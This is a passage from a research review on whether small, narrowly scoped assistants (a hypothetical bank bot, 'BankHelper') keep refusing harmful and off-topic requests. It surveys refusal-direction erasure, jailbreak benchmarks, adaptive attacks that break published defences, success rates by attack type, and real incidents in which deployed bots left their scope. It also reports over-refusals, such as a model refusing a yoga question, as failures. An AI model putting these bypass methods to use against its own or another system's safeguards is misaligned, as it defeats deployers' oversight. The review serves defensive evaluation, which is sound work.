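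A counting error made the result look much worse in the first version of Paramkusham's paper, which reported that training Llama on legal text had raised its failure rate from 13% to 70%. The fine-tuned model was writing "I can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the program that counted refusals was searching for a straight one, so it missed these refusals. This error is worth checking for in any test that counts refusals by searching for words, including a bank's test of BankHelper.

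Paramkusham also tried three ways of preserving the models' refusals, but none made the two models that already refused well any safer. Mixing "safety" examples into the training data raised their failure rate by 9.6 points on average. The examples were replies that people had preferred in an Anthropic dataset, and most of them are helpful answers, not refusals. Training Gemma on such examples alone raised its failure rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. A bank could make the same mistake by building a scope-training set with thousands of good banking answers and very few refusals.

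Results from this mixing method also varied widely between runs. Three Gemma models trained for finance on the same kind of data, differing only in the random seed, failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the harmful requests. A bank that gets a good score with BankHelper can't assume that retraining it with the same settings will give a similar model, so it has to repeat the refusal tests each time.

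Paramkusham sent the harmful requests as they were, so none of these figures involve jailbreaks. The tests also didn't include off-topic questions. The figures show that giving a small model a specialised job usually makes it only slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests. That is reassuring for a bank, but the bank can't use these figures to judge whether the model will stay on topic.

### Whether the two refusals share a mechanism

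If the same internal process produced both kinds of refusal, an attack that disabled it would work on both. The best-known evidence about such a process comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Arditi and colleagues recorded the models' activations for 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. At a given layer and position, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

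r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. They calculated it at every layer and at several positions just after the request, then kept the version that controlled refusal best. To erase the direction from a set of activations x, they removed the part of x that points along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Erasing the direction throughout the model greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding r at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

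Anyone with the model's weights can erase the direction permanently, without any examples of harmful answers. A customer typing into BankHelper can't do that directly. But Arditi and colleagues found that some text strings, found by computer search and added to a request, suppress the same direction. If scope refusal also depends on this direction, a string that gets a model to explain bomb-making might also get it to answer an off-topic question about falling stones.

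Arditi and colleagues used only harmful requests to find the direction, so their results don't show whether scope refusal depends on it. One result suggests that refusals based on a system prompt may partly survive without the direction. After they erased it from Llama-2 7B, attacks succeeded on 79.9% of harmful requests with no system prompt but only 22.6% with the model's default one, which contains safety rules. For Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, the system prompt made little difference. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts didn't fully explain the difference between the models, and that model families may respond differently to system prompts in general. The Llama rules were also about safety rather than scope, so these results are only a hint about what would happen with BankHelper's system prompt.

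*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of other kinds of refusal. The researchers calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some sets involved harm, while others contained incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treated the model as a person. None involved a topic restriction from a deployer, though the requests for professional advice resemble the loan and investment questions that BankHelper must refuse.

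In the Gemma model, the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but distinct. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety sets. This suggests that non-safety refusals depend partly on something other than that direction.

But their results aren't entirely consistent. In a test that pooled harmful requests with others the models should refuse, erasing the safety direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse of safety refusals, or with Arditi and colleagues' finding. Erasing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, which suggests that the different kinds of refusal have a substantial part in common.

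Unlike erasing a direction, adding any of the 11 usually made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected the explanation the models gave, such as illegality or confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found something similar for refusals based on a lack of knowledge. Adding either a knowledge direction or a safety direction generally made refusal more likely, but the model gave different reasons for refusing.

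These results fit a picture in which models have different ways of recognising that they should refuse, which feed into a largely shared way of refusing. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a restriction with these two parts. They made a general refusal direction, v, by comparing refusals of harmless requests with cooperative replies to the same requests. They also made a condition direction, c, which represents a subject such as legal advice. While the model runs, the software changes its activations h as follows:

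h′ = h + f · α · v

The switch f is 1 when the activations meet the condition and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength. With the condition "not about legal advice", the model refuses everything except legal questions, and its weights don't change. Lee and colleagues worked with models of 1.8 to 32 billion parameters. With this method, a deployer can build scope refusal from a general refusal mechanism, though scope training alone may not produce the same arrangement.

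If a model uses the same mechanism to refuse harmful and off-topic requests, but recognises them separately, some attacks should work against both kinds of refusal and others shouldn't. Adding a cooperative opening to the request might work against both by interfering with the shared mechanism. Disguising a physics question as a banking question interferes with recognising the topic, so a model's ability to recognise requests about bombs wouldn't help. A fairly simple experiment would be to take a model trained to refuse off-topic requests, erase the refusal direction calculated from harmful requests, and ask it plain physics questions. There seems to be no published result of this kind.

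### How far a learned refusal reaches

Even with a shared mechanism, a model has to recognise a request before it can refuse it, and recognition may depend on how closely the request resembles its training examples. In *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Paul Wang (2026) studied this by fine-tuning models on 47 jailbreak prompts, chosen from a collection of more than 80,000 because they had many close neighbours. He then tested the models on 2,999 other prompts at varying distances from the training examples.

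The distance between two prompts is calculated from the model's own embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompts, after reducing the number of dimensions. The three models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each have 7 or 8 billion parameters. If refusal drops steeply as distance grows, the model has learned to recognise particular kinds of prompt, whereas if refusal stays level, it has learned something more general.

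Two other experiments suggest that protection drops steeply against jailbreaks unlike those used in training, at least for some kinds of training. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B so that successful jailbreak prompts produced activations more like those of unsuccessful ones. Compliance fell from 46% to 7%, but they had split one pool of prompts at random into training and test sets, so most test prompts probably closely resembled prompts in the training set. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on categories of jailbreak that its safety training had left out, and most of those categories succeeded more often after the training.

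The methods and attacks differ too much to combine these results into one curve, but the results are consistent with those for scope refusal in Mistral-7B, where fine-tuning on a narrow range of refusals generalized poorly to unseen kinds of off-topic request. A low attack success rate, for harm or for scope, is hard to interpret without knowing how the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

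Training BankHelper against harmful jailbreaks may not help much with disguised off-topic requests, because the two are so different. A physics question disguised as an audit has little in common with a request for a weapon disguised as fiction, and is probably more like a real banking question. Scope training on plain physics questions could fall short for a similar reason, since the disguise makes the request less like the examples the model learned to refuse and more like those it learned to answer. The obvious thing to try seems to be adding varied disguised requests to the refusal data, along with enough answered questions about genuine audits and transactions that the model doesn't start refusing those too.

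### What has carried over so far

The clearest evidence that training to recognize off-topic requests also helps against harmful ones comes from Chua and colleagues' 33-million-parameter filter, which caught between 82% and 99% of harmful requests in four collections. None of the collections had been adapted to the assistant's job. In its topic-following work, NVIDIA claims a similar benefit for trained models. Neither result establishes that a small model trained to refuse off-topic requests also resists harmful requests disguised as on-topic ones.

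There is no comparable positive result in the other direction, from refusing harmful requests to refusing off-topic ones. Llama-3.1 8B tends to answer off-topic questions, which is evidence against expecting such a result, at least for models that have only been instructed to stay on topic. The experiments on refusal directions don't rule out that some attacks work on both kinds of refusal in models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, but they didn't include scope-trained models.

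A bank can test the two kinds of refusal separately instead of assuming that success at one carries over to the other. Harmless physics questions, both plain and disguised, test whether the model refuses off-topic requests when it has no safety reason to refuse. Harmful banking questions, such as how to hide the source of a cash deposit, test whether it refuses harmful requests when the topic alone gives it little reason to.

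## How benchmark jailbreak sets compare with the attacks people make

A bank testing BankHelper before launch will probably start with a published jailbreak benchmark, because writing attacks takes skill and the published ones are free. A good score is useful to the bank only if the benchmark's attacks resemble what its customers would try.

### How a benchmark is put together

A jailbreak benchmark needs a list of requests that the model should refuse, a way of turning each request into an attack, and a judge that decides whether the attack worked. The tester can paste each request into fixed templates or use an algorithm that writes a new attack every time. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) used templates to combine 100 harmful requests with nine kinds of attack, which gave 900 prompts.

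Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, define the attack success rate formally. Let q be a plain request from a list D, J the jailbreak that rewrites it, M the model under test, and R a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then:

ASR = (1/|D|) · Σ R(q, M(J(q)))

The sum runs over every q in D. The judge gets the plain request q along with the model's reply, because the rewritten version J(q) may hide what the attacker wants. If a judge of BankHelper got only a story about a bank audit instead of the plain request, it could easily classify the reply as help with an audit. The judge also needs BankHelper's scope, which the formula leaves out.

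The table describes five common sets. The figures for JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak come from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025).

| Set | Origin | Size | What the requests are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023, from the researchers behind an automated search for jailbreak text | Several hundred requests | Harmful instructions and content |
| HarmBench | 2024, a shared test for attacks and defences with its own automatic judge | Several hundred requests | Harmful behaviour of many kinds |
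| JailbreakBench | 2024, 55% new and 45% from older sets, including AdvBench | 100 harmful requests, paired with harmless ones | Harmful behaviour of many kinds |
| StrongREJECT | 2024, carefully filtered | 313 requests | Six categories of misuse |
| WildJailbreak | 2024, synthetic | 262,000 examples, with 2,213 more prompts for testing | Harmful content, plus harmless prompts that test for over-refusal |

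AdvBench and JailbreakBench overlap, so passing both is weaker evidence than passing two independent tests. Results also depend on which set the tester picks. Using the same model, attacks and judge for both sets, Bin Safi found that the model failed to refuse 58.1% of attacks built on requests from a set called MaliciousInstruct, but 42.8% of those built on AdvBench. Differences in subject matter explain part of that gap, and chance could explain the rest.

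### What people want from a customer-service bot

Someone who misuses a bank's assistant is more likely to want a free general-purpose chatbot, as in the story about Chipotle's bot, or a discount or an exception to the rules, than a bomb recipe. Lei and colleagues' disguised exam questions cover something like the first of these goals.

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) built a benchmark around customers who want more than the rules allow. It has ten imaginary assistants, including one for a bank, and 100 attack scripts, about ten for each assistant. Five large models answered each script once. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored every reply from 0 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

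Attacks succeeded most often against the airline assistant, at about 56%, followed by the hotel front desk at 28%. Rates were roughly 13% to 17% for the bank, the car dealer and an electronics shop's hotline, and between 2% and 6% for the healthcare, housing and second-hand marketplace assistants. After adjusting for the assistant and the judge, success rates ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. The table gives adjusted rates for each kind of attack.

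| Kind of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to join | 26.2% |
| Adding nonsense text, links or pressure at the end | 19.3% |
| Role play or claimed authority | 12.3% |
| Encoding or otherwise obscuring the request | 12.3% |
| Telling the model to ignore its rules | 10.2% |

Zhang wrote about ten scripts per assistant, so the ranking of industries may partly reflect the choice of scripts. The judges also rated how far the assistant agreed to the request, not whether it broke the company's policy. An assistant that promised to do something it couldn't scored 4. That score may be right for a promised refund, since the company may have to honour it, but an attacker gains nothing from a promise to send a file the assistant can't open.

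Many of the scripts ask for other people's private data instead of money, and none of the five models is small, so the results are more useful to a bank for choosing what to test than for predicting rates. A model trained to refuse physics, poems and recipes hasn't learned to refuse requests for fee waivers, because those are a banking subject. The bank would have to add such requests to the refusal data, as with loan questions.

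A contest at Sapienza University of Rome included a task closer to breaking scope refusal, which was to break an arbitrary restriction that the organisers had written into the system prompt. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model with 7 billion parameters. The students worked in two-hour sessions on nine tasks, which also included getting harmful information and revealing a hidden word.

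That task had a success rate of 48%, compared with 13.6% across all 1,364 conversations. A small model can therefore resist most attempts to get harmful content and still easily break a rule its deployer made up. A bank that looked only at harmful requests would have greatly overestimated this model's resistance to jailbreaks. The result doesn't show how well scope training would hold up, because the restriction was only an instruction.

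### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

A determined attacker responds to a refusal by trying something else, which a fixed set of test prompts can't capture. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by attacking 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attack: a search guided by the model's internal calculations, a language model trained by trial and error to write better attacks, a search in which a language model repeatedly alters the most successful prompts, and a contest with over 500 human participants.

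Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the trusted request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

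All three defences are meant to stop instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, so the attacker isn't the user. But Prompt Sandwiching resembles the reminders Lei and colleagues placed after the customer's message, which worked well against fixed disguises. The bank shouldn't assume those reminders would work as well against someone who keeps adjusting the disguise.

Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% attack success on HarmBench against circuit breakers, one of the methods Yunis and colleagues found most robust for limiting a model's scope. Their attack produced ordinary text that a customer could paste into a chat window, unlike the earlier attack that reached 100%. Finding such text may take a lot of computing, which the researchers deliberately did not limit tightly.

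Separate filters did only slightly better. Adaptive search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past a fourth 71% of the time. But the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a bank would not show its customers. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

People did better than the automated search. On a subset of the tests, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one person in a large group succeeded on every test. A single customer would do much worse, but if the bank mainly fears an embarrassing screenshot, one success among thousands of customers may be enough to produce it.

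An attacker can also adapt by choosing among known jailbreaks. Shukla and colleagues used 70 of them against 15 downloadable models, which ranged from 270 million to 120 billion parameters. A simple algorithm tried different jailbreaks on harmful requests and shifted towards the ones that worked on each model. Its success rate averaged as high as 97% across the models. On OpenAI's two open models, it did around 40% better than the jailbreaks that work best on average across models.

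Many benchmark results, including those of Wang and colleagues, are averages over several attacks, but an attacker can choose whichever works best. If seven jailbreaks fail against BankHelper and an eighth always works, the average success rate is 12.5%, but anyone who finds the eighth will succeed every time. The bank should therefore look at the success rate of the most effective attack as well as the average.

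One defence did survive adaptive attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model, adjusting its strategy to the replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary program code that checked each outgoing reply let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily search a reply for a known secret, but there is no list of forbidden strings that would catch off-topic replies such as physics answers, recipes and poems. A bank would need another model to recognise those, and an attacker could try to fool that model too.

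### Old prompts

Once a set of jailbreaks is public, developers can train on it. A model may then refuse those prompts because it has learned their wording, but still comply with new ones.

The clearest evidence comes from *Do Anything Now*, in which Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreaks that people had shared online and tried them on successive versions of ChatGPT. After an update in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. The researchers then reworded the most effective prompts. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the prompts' exact wording. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so the improvement might have come from a filter that recognised known prompts rather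 than from new training.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger contrast for a jailbreak detector with 184 million parameters. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench requests it hadn't seen. The researchers call this memorisation, but the two tests may also contain different kinds of request. A detector that looks for the wording of jailbreaks could miss a harmful request that contains no such wording.

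Researchers who build defences often train and test on the same benchmark. The training and test jailbreaks for *SafeInt* (2025) both came from AdvBench requests rewritten by the same algorithm. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 HarmBench requests for training and 100 others in the same format for testing. No request appears in both sets, but the test shows little about how the defence handles unfamiliar attacks. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used a better design, training on data from HarmBench and measuring success rates on other collections, including jailbreaks that people had labelled by hand.

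Real attacks may not change very quickly, though. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 dated jailbreaks from 2023 and trained a detector on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so it still caught more than nine in ten. When the researchers retrained the detector every week on its own labels, it missed only 0.3% and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

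The true rate of change may be higher. Piet and colleagues drew many of their examples from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023. If it did, later months contain many repeats of older prompts. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

The same problem will affect tests of scope refusal as they become popular. Lei and colleagues' disguised questions are public, so a developer could train a model on them and then report a high score. A bank can avoid this by writing some disguised questions of its own and keeping them out of the training data.

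### How long the attacks last

Most of these tests consist of one prompt and one scored reply. Zhang scored only the assistant's first reply, and Piet and colleagues left out attacks that take several messages. A customer can keep sending messages, and Lei and colleagues found that larger models became much easier to fool once they had answered one disguised request.

In the Sapienza contest, conversations contained about three attacking prompts on average, and successful ones were hardly longer than the rest. This doesn't rule out that extra messages help, because people may stop when they succeed and give up when they see no progress. Gradually leading the model towards the forbidden request did well, succeeding in 12 of the 36 conversations where students used this technique alone. The numbers are small, but a test that sends a single prompt can't include this technique.

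Three prompts is still a short conversation. The students had two hours for their tasks, and someone with more time and no message limit could try much longer conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues plan a second contest with longer conversations.

### What people try, and how often it works

Shen and colleagues searched Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets for prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 15,140 prompts they found, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts. Most of these accounts posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts.

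Role play and invented situations are very common in such collections. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), an early study of existing jailbreaks, found that pretending was the most common type. In the Sapienza contest, 51% of conversations used impersonation or fiction. The table shows how the main kinds of attack performed in that contest. Many conversations used several kinds, so they count in more than one row.

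| Kind of attack | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made text from automated searches | 51 | 23.5% |
| Misleading examples, false facts or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Claimed special privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
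| Encoding and obscured wording | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

Students obscured their wording in only about 10% of conversations, and this worked less often than any other technique. By contrast, most of the jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' tests encoded the question. Benchmarks can easily end up with many encoded questions because a program can produce them, whereas people seem to prefer telling stories.

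People make up a novel or a character without rules to get harmful content from a general chatbot. An ordinary story about bank business might work better for getting physics answers from BankHelper, but these collections rarely include stories like that. They cover attacks on general chatbots, so they can't show how often customers of narrow assistants would think of using one.

Whether real attacks work better than benchmark attacks depends mostly on which attacks are counted. The students' 13.6% success rate in the contest is low compared with the rates in Wang and colleagues' survey, but most of the attacks in that survey needed more than ordinary messages. Shen and colleagues found five shared prompts that worked 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those were the best of a large collection, while the students' rate includes every failed idea.

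A low rate per conversation is also less reassuring than it looks, because people copy what works. Piet and colleagues believe that most real jailbreaks are reusable templates into which a user can paste any request. If someone posted a template that worked on BankHelper, others could reuse it, and its author's success rate would no longer matter much.

### Why fixed benchmarks are still useful

Fixed benchmarks are useful despite these problems. A bank can run the same prompts every time it retrains BankHelper, which matters because training runs with identical settings can produce very different refusal rates. It can also compare two models on the same prompts. An adaptive attacker uses different attacks on each model, so it is harder to tell whether one model is stronger or its attacker was less lucky. Even adaptive tests often start from a fixed list of requests. Nasr and colleagues,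 for example, used HarmBench.

A fixed test can also prove that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. If BankHelper answers 40 of 100 disguised physics questions, no later test can show that it resists such questions. If it refuses all 100, an attacker may still succeed with wording that nobody tried. Even when a defense passes, Nasr and colleagues write, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

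The bank has to run the test with its own system prompt to get a result that applies to its assistant. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), researchers gave a model various roles that users had shared online. The jailbreak success rate was 50 percentage points above the model's usual rate when it played a philosophy tutor and 10 points below when it played a performance engineer. The role's subject didn't readily explain the differences, so the bank can't predict whether its own prompt will raise or lower the rate.

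### Judging a scope refusal

Even a failure is conclusive only if the judge scored the response correctly, and judges built for harmful requests can score responses to off-topic ones very inaccurately. HarmBench's judge checks for harmful content, so BankHelper could answer every physics question and still get a perfect score.

Searching for refusal phrases avoids that problem but creates others. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if any of 30 phrases appears anywhere in it. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) uses a list of refusal openings that includes "sorry" and "I apologize". If BankHelper replied, "Sorry for the wait! The stone is moving at about 20 metres per second," a search for "sorry" would count this answer as a refusal. Customer-service bots apologise a lot, so this mistake could be common.

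Some replies refuse and then answer anyway. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak that produced a refusal followed by the forbidden answer. The researchers measured refusal from the reply's first token, which was "I" in both the real refusal and the false one. A judge has to read the whole reply to catch a false refusal.

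Language models can judge whole replies, but different models give very different verdicts. Bin Safi gave eight of them the same 900 replies from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under attack, with the same instructions to label each reply as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows six of the eight judges.

| Judge | Labelled as compliance | Labelled as anything but refusal |
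|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% |

The three small judges in the table labelled most compliant replies as evasions. On 900 replies from a different model, the Llama judge labelled none as compliant, but it still agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78% of the time. Labelling every reply a refusal would have produced 71.6% agreement, because the reference judge labelled that share of the replies as refusals.

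Bin Safi suggests that the small judges went by style. Their instructions described evasions as replies that retreat into fiction, role play or general education without giving harmful detail. Many attacks ask for the harmful detail inside a story, and the small judges apparently labelled such replies as evasions because they were stories, even when they contained the detail. Nobody has tested whether small judges make a similar mistake with scope, but they could plausibly mark a physics answer as on-topic if it appeared inside a report on a bank audit. A bank might well choose a small judge for the same reasons it chose a small model, cost and privacy.

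Larger judges agree more about compliance but still disagree about what counts as a refusal. For example, a reply is hard to classify when it helps with the opposite of the request, such as explaining how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. Classifying such replies as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 points under one judge.

Redirection causes similar trouble, and an assistant like BankHelper redirects people all the time. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), a study of spoken harmful requests, a GPT-4.1 judge and human annotators sorted replies into refusals, successful jailbreaks and deflections (replies that went off the subject). In 360 comparisons, the judge and the humans disagreed only twice over whether a reply was a refusal or a jailbreak, but 39 times over whether it was a deflection or a jailbreak.

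Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Two of Bin Safi's human annotators agreed on 85% of one sample and 79% of another. Human annotators marked about 27% to 28% of replies as compliant, while the reference judge marked roughly 15% to 17% of the same replies, so even a capable judge may miss many successful jailbreaks.

A judge model can also refuse to score replies, as Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes did in Zhang's tests when the attacks were encoded, including one attack that the assistant had refused. Zhang scored these replies by hand, according to the main text, but left them out of the analysis, according to an appendix. Leaving out attacks that the assistant refused would make encoding look more successful than it was.

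Partial answers are harder to label when testing for scope than when testing for harm. When BankHelper correctly answers only the banking part of a mixed message, a judge with two labels could call the reply either a refusal or a success for the attacker. If BankHelper declines the physics question but names the formula, a student may have everything they need. The bank could use separate labels for full answers, partial answers, redirections and refusals, publish the count for each, and have a person read some replies from every group. A label that the judge almost never uses would then be easy to notice, as the Llama judge's missing compliance label was.

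## What deployed systems show and what their builders report

Customers' conversations with live chatbots would be the best evidence of how scope refusal holds up in practice, but companies mostly keep them private. The public evidence is news stories about assistants that went off topic and technical reports from their builders. News stories leave out failed attempts to take an assistant off topic, so only the technical reports can give a failure rate, and only for attacks the builder chose.

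### Amazon's shopping assistant

Amazon built its shopping assistant, Rufus, to answer questions about products. In July 2024 a tweet drew attention to people using it for other things. Dror and Lanyado wrote in *Bad Rufus* (2024) that it would respond to "almost any question under the sun". They published this through Lasso, a security company with a commercial interest in such stories, but later reports describe much the same behaviour.

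In March 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that a user had asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, a modelling question about turning a robot's sensor data into digital data. Rufus answered quickly and gave a correct formula, although jailbreaks can make a model much less accurate, as Nikolić and colleagues found with school maths.

Fast Company's April 2026 article *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes Reddit users who worked out in late 2025 that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude, with a simple keyword filter to block general use. They claimed to have got around the restriction by arguing with Rufus or just telling it to stop refusing. If the refusals came from the filter, these users bypassed keyword matching rather than a refusal trained into the model.

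Fast Company also reports that, in one case, Rufus refused to help find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to get dangerous chemicals. Making Rufus stricter across the board wouldn't have fixed both errors, because the first was already an unnecessary refusal.

The article supports its account of late 2025 with Dror and Lanyado's line about any question under the sun, but they wrote it more than a year earlier, so it is evidence only about the 2024 episode.

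Amazon says Rufus, which it renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, runs on several models, including Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom-built model. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Sonnet's size, but it is almost certainly far larger than 8 billion parameters. We can't tell from these accounts whether Amazon trained any of the models to refuse off-topic requests. Rufus's failures show that a narrow assistant can go off topic even when a rich and capable company builds it, but they aren't evidence about small models or about training models to refuse off-topic requests.

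It is also hard to tell where Rufus's scope ends. Amazon advertises that Rufus answers questions "not obviously related to shopping", such as what a customer needs to make a soufflé, so someone who gets cooking advice from it may not have bypassed a restriction. The robotics formula is much harder to explain as an in-scope answer.

### Other assistants that left their scope

The table lists five other incidents. The DPD story comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, the Chevrolet story from Fast Company, and the other three from McLaughlin and Holmes.

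| Assistant | What it produced | How the user got it | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPD, parcel delivery | A poem about its own uselessness | A customer's queries | Not known |
| Chevrolet dealer in California | Agreement to sell a $76,000 car for $1 | An instruction to agree with everything | ChatGPT |
| Gap, clothing | Answers about sex toys and Nazi Germany | Persuasion by a "bad actor" | Not known |
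| Glean, workplace search | How much vodka to buy for a party | A plain question | Not known |
| AutoRabit, software tools | Advice on doses of magic mushrooms | A plain question | Not known |

The Glean and AutoRabit bots answered a reporter's ordinary questions about a party and about drugs without a jailbreak. Glean's bot then gave medical and legal advice about what to do if a guest got hurt. Like Llama-3.1 8B in Lei and colleagues' benchmark, these bots did little to refuse off-topic requests, so an attack would have had little to overcome. The reporter found both bots on a single Monday, which suggests that such bots weren't rare, but he didn't report how many others he tried.

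The Gap case is closer to a jailbreak because the user had to convince the bot. It isn't clear how, so we can't tell whether the user used a disguise like the ones in Lei and colleagues' benchmark. The Chevrolet user overrode the bot's instructions, but the conversation was still about buying a car, so this was more like talking BankHelper into a fee waiver than getting it to answer physics questions.

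Air Canada's chatbot, often included in lists like this one, gave a wrong answer to an in-scope question without being attacked, so training it to refuse off-topic requests wouldn't have helped. It invented a refund policy, and a customer bought full-price tickets expecting a partial refund. The airline argued that the bot was a separate legal entity outside its control, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for the information on its website.

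None of these incidents is known to involve a small model or one that had scope training. They are useful mainly as a list of things to test. For instance, a bank could ask BankHelper for a poem insulting the bank before making it available to customers.

### Two stories the companies dispute

Some of the most widely shared incidents may never have happened. In spring 2026, social media users claimed that McDonald's support bot would debug Python code for free. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this. The source may have wanted to protect McDonald's, but the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, which fits a hoax better than a trick many people had tried themselves.

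Chipotle's case is less clear. The company's external communications manager said the viral post about its bot, Pepper, was Photoshopped, and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". But in June 2026 Gizmodo reported that developers had found Pepper could write new Python code. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how Pepper's chat function communicates with its server and built a way for other software to use Pepper. Another, Rob Dezendorf, connected this to a coding tool. Chipotle then changed its system to stop them, although a law professor told Gizmodo the project hadn't meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs.

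These accounts can't both be right, but the original incident probably happened. Dezendorf called his project a joke at first, but he published the code, and connecting a coding tool to a bot that can't code would have been pointless. CX Foundation also treated the incident as real. However, nobody independent seems to have tested Pepper before the fix. Pepper runs on Amelia, conversation software from IPsoft, and the size of any language model behind it isn't known.

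Soltan's method also matters for BankHelper's threat model because a program connected to the bank's server can send thousands of messages, while someone using the chat window types one at a time. If the bank caps the number of messages, it has to enforce the cap on its server, not in the web page. The server should also add the system prompt, because a program that replaces the web page could otherwise leave it out.

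### Why a lack of reported failures proves little

Finding no news stories about small scope-trained models going off topic doesn't show that the training works. Reporters write about companies their readers know, and many of those companies use large commercial models. A small model that answers students' questions about exam rules could fail every day without anyone writing about it.

People who find a way to get free answers also have a reason to keep quiet, because publicity can lead the company to shut it down. Chipotle shut down Dezendorf's project once he publicised it.

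*AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot* (Olson, 2025) describes firms that are abandoning chatbots because users get them to go off topic despite guardrails. If companies are most likely to withdraw the chatbots that fail most, the ones still running will look more robust than a typical new one.

Builders may have much better data than the public. According to CX Foundation, many platforms for customer-service bots include tools that simulate thousands of customer conversations to find failures before launch. A company that runs such a tool could calculate in an afternoon how often its bot refuses off-topic requests and how often it wrongly refuses on-topic ones, but it has little incentive to publish either rate.

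### A builder that tested its own small models

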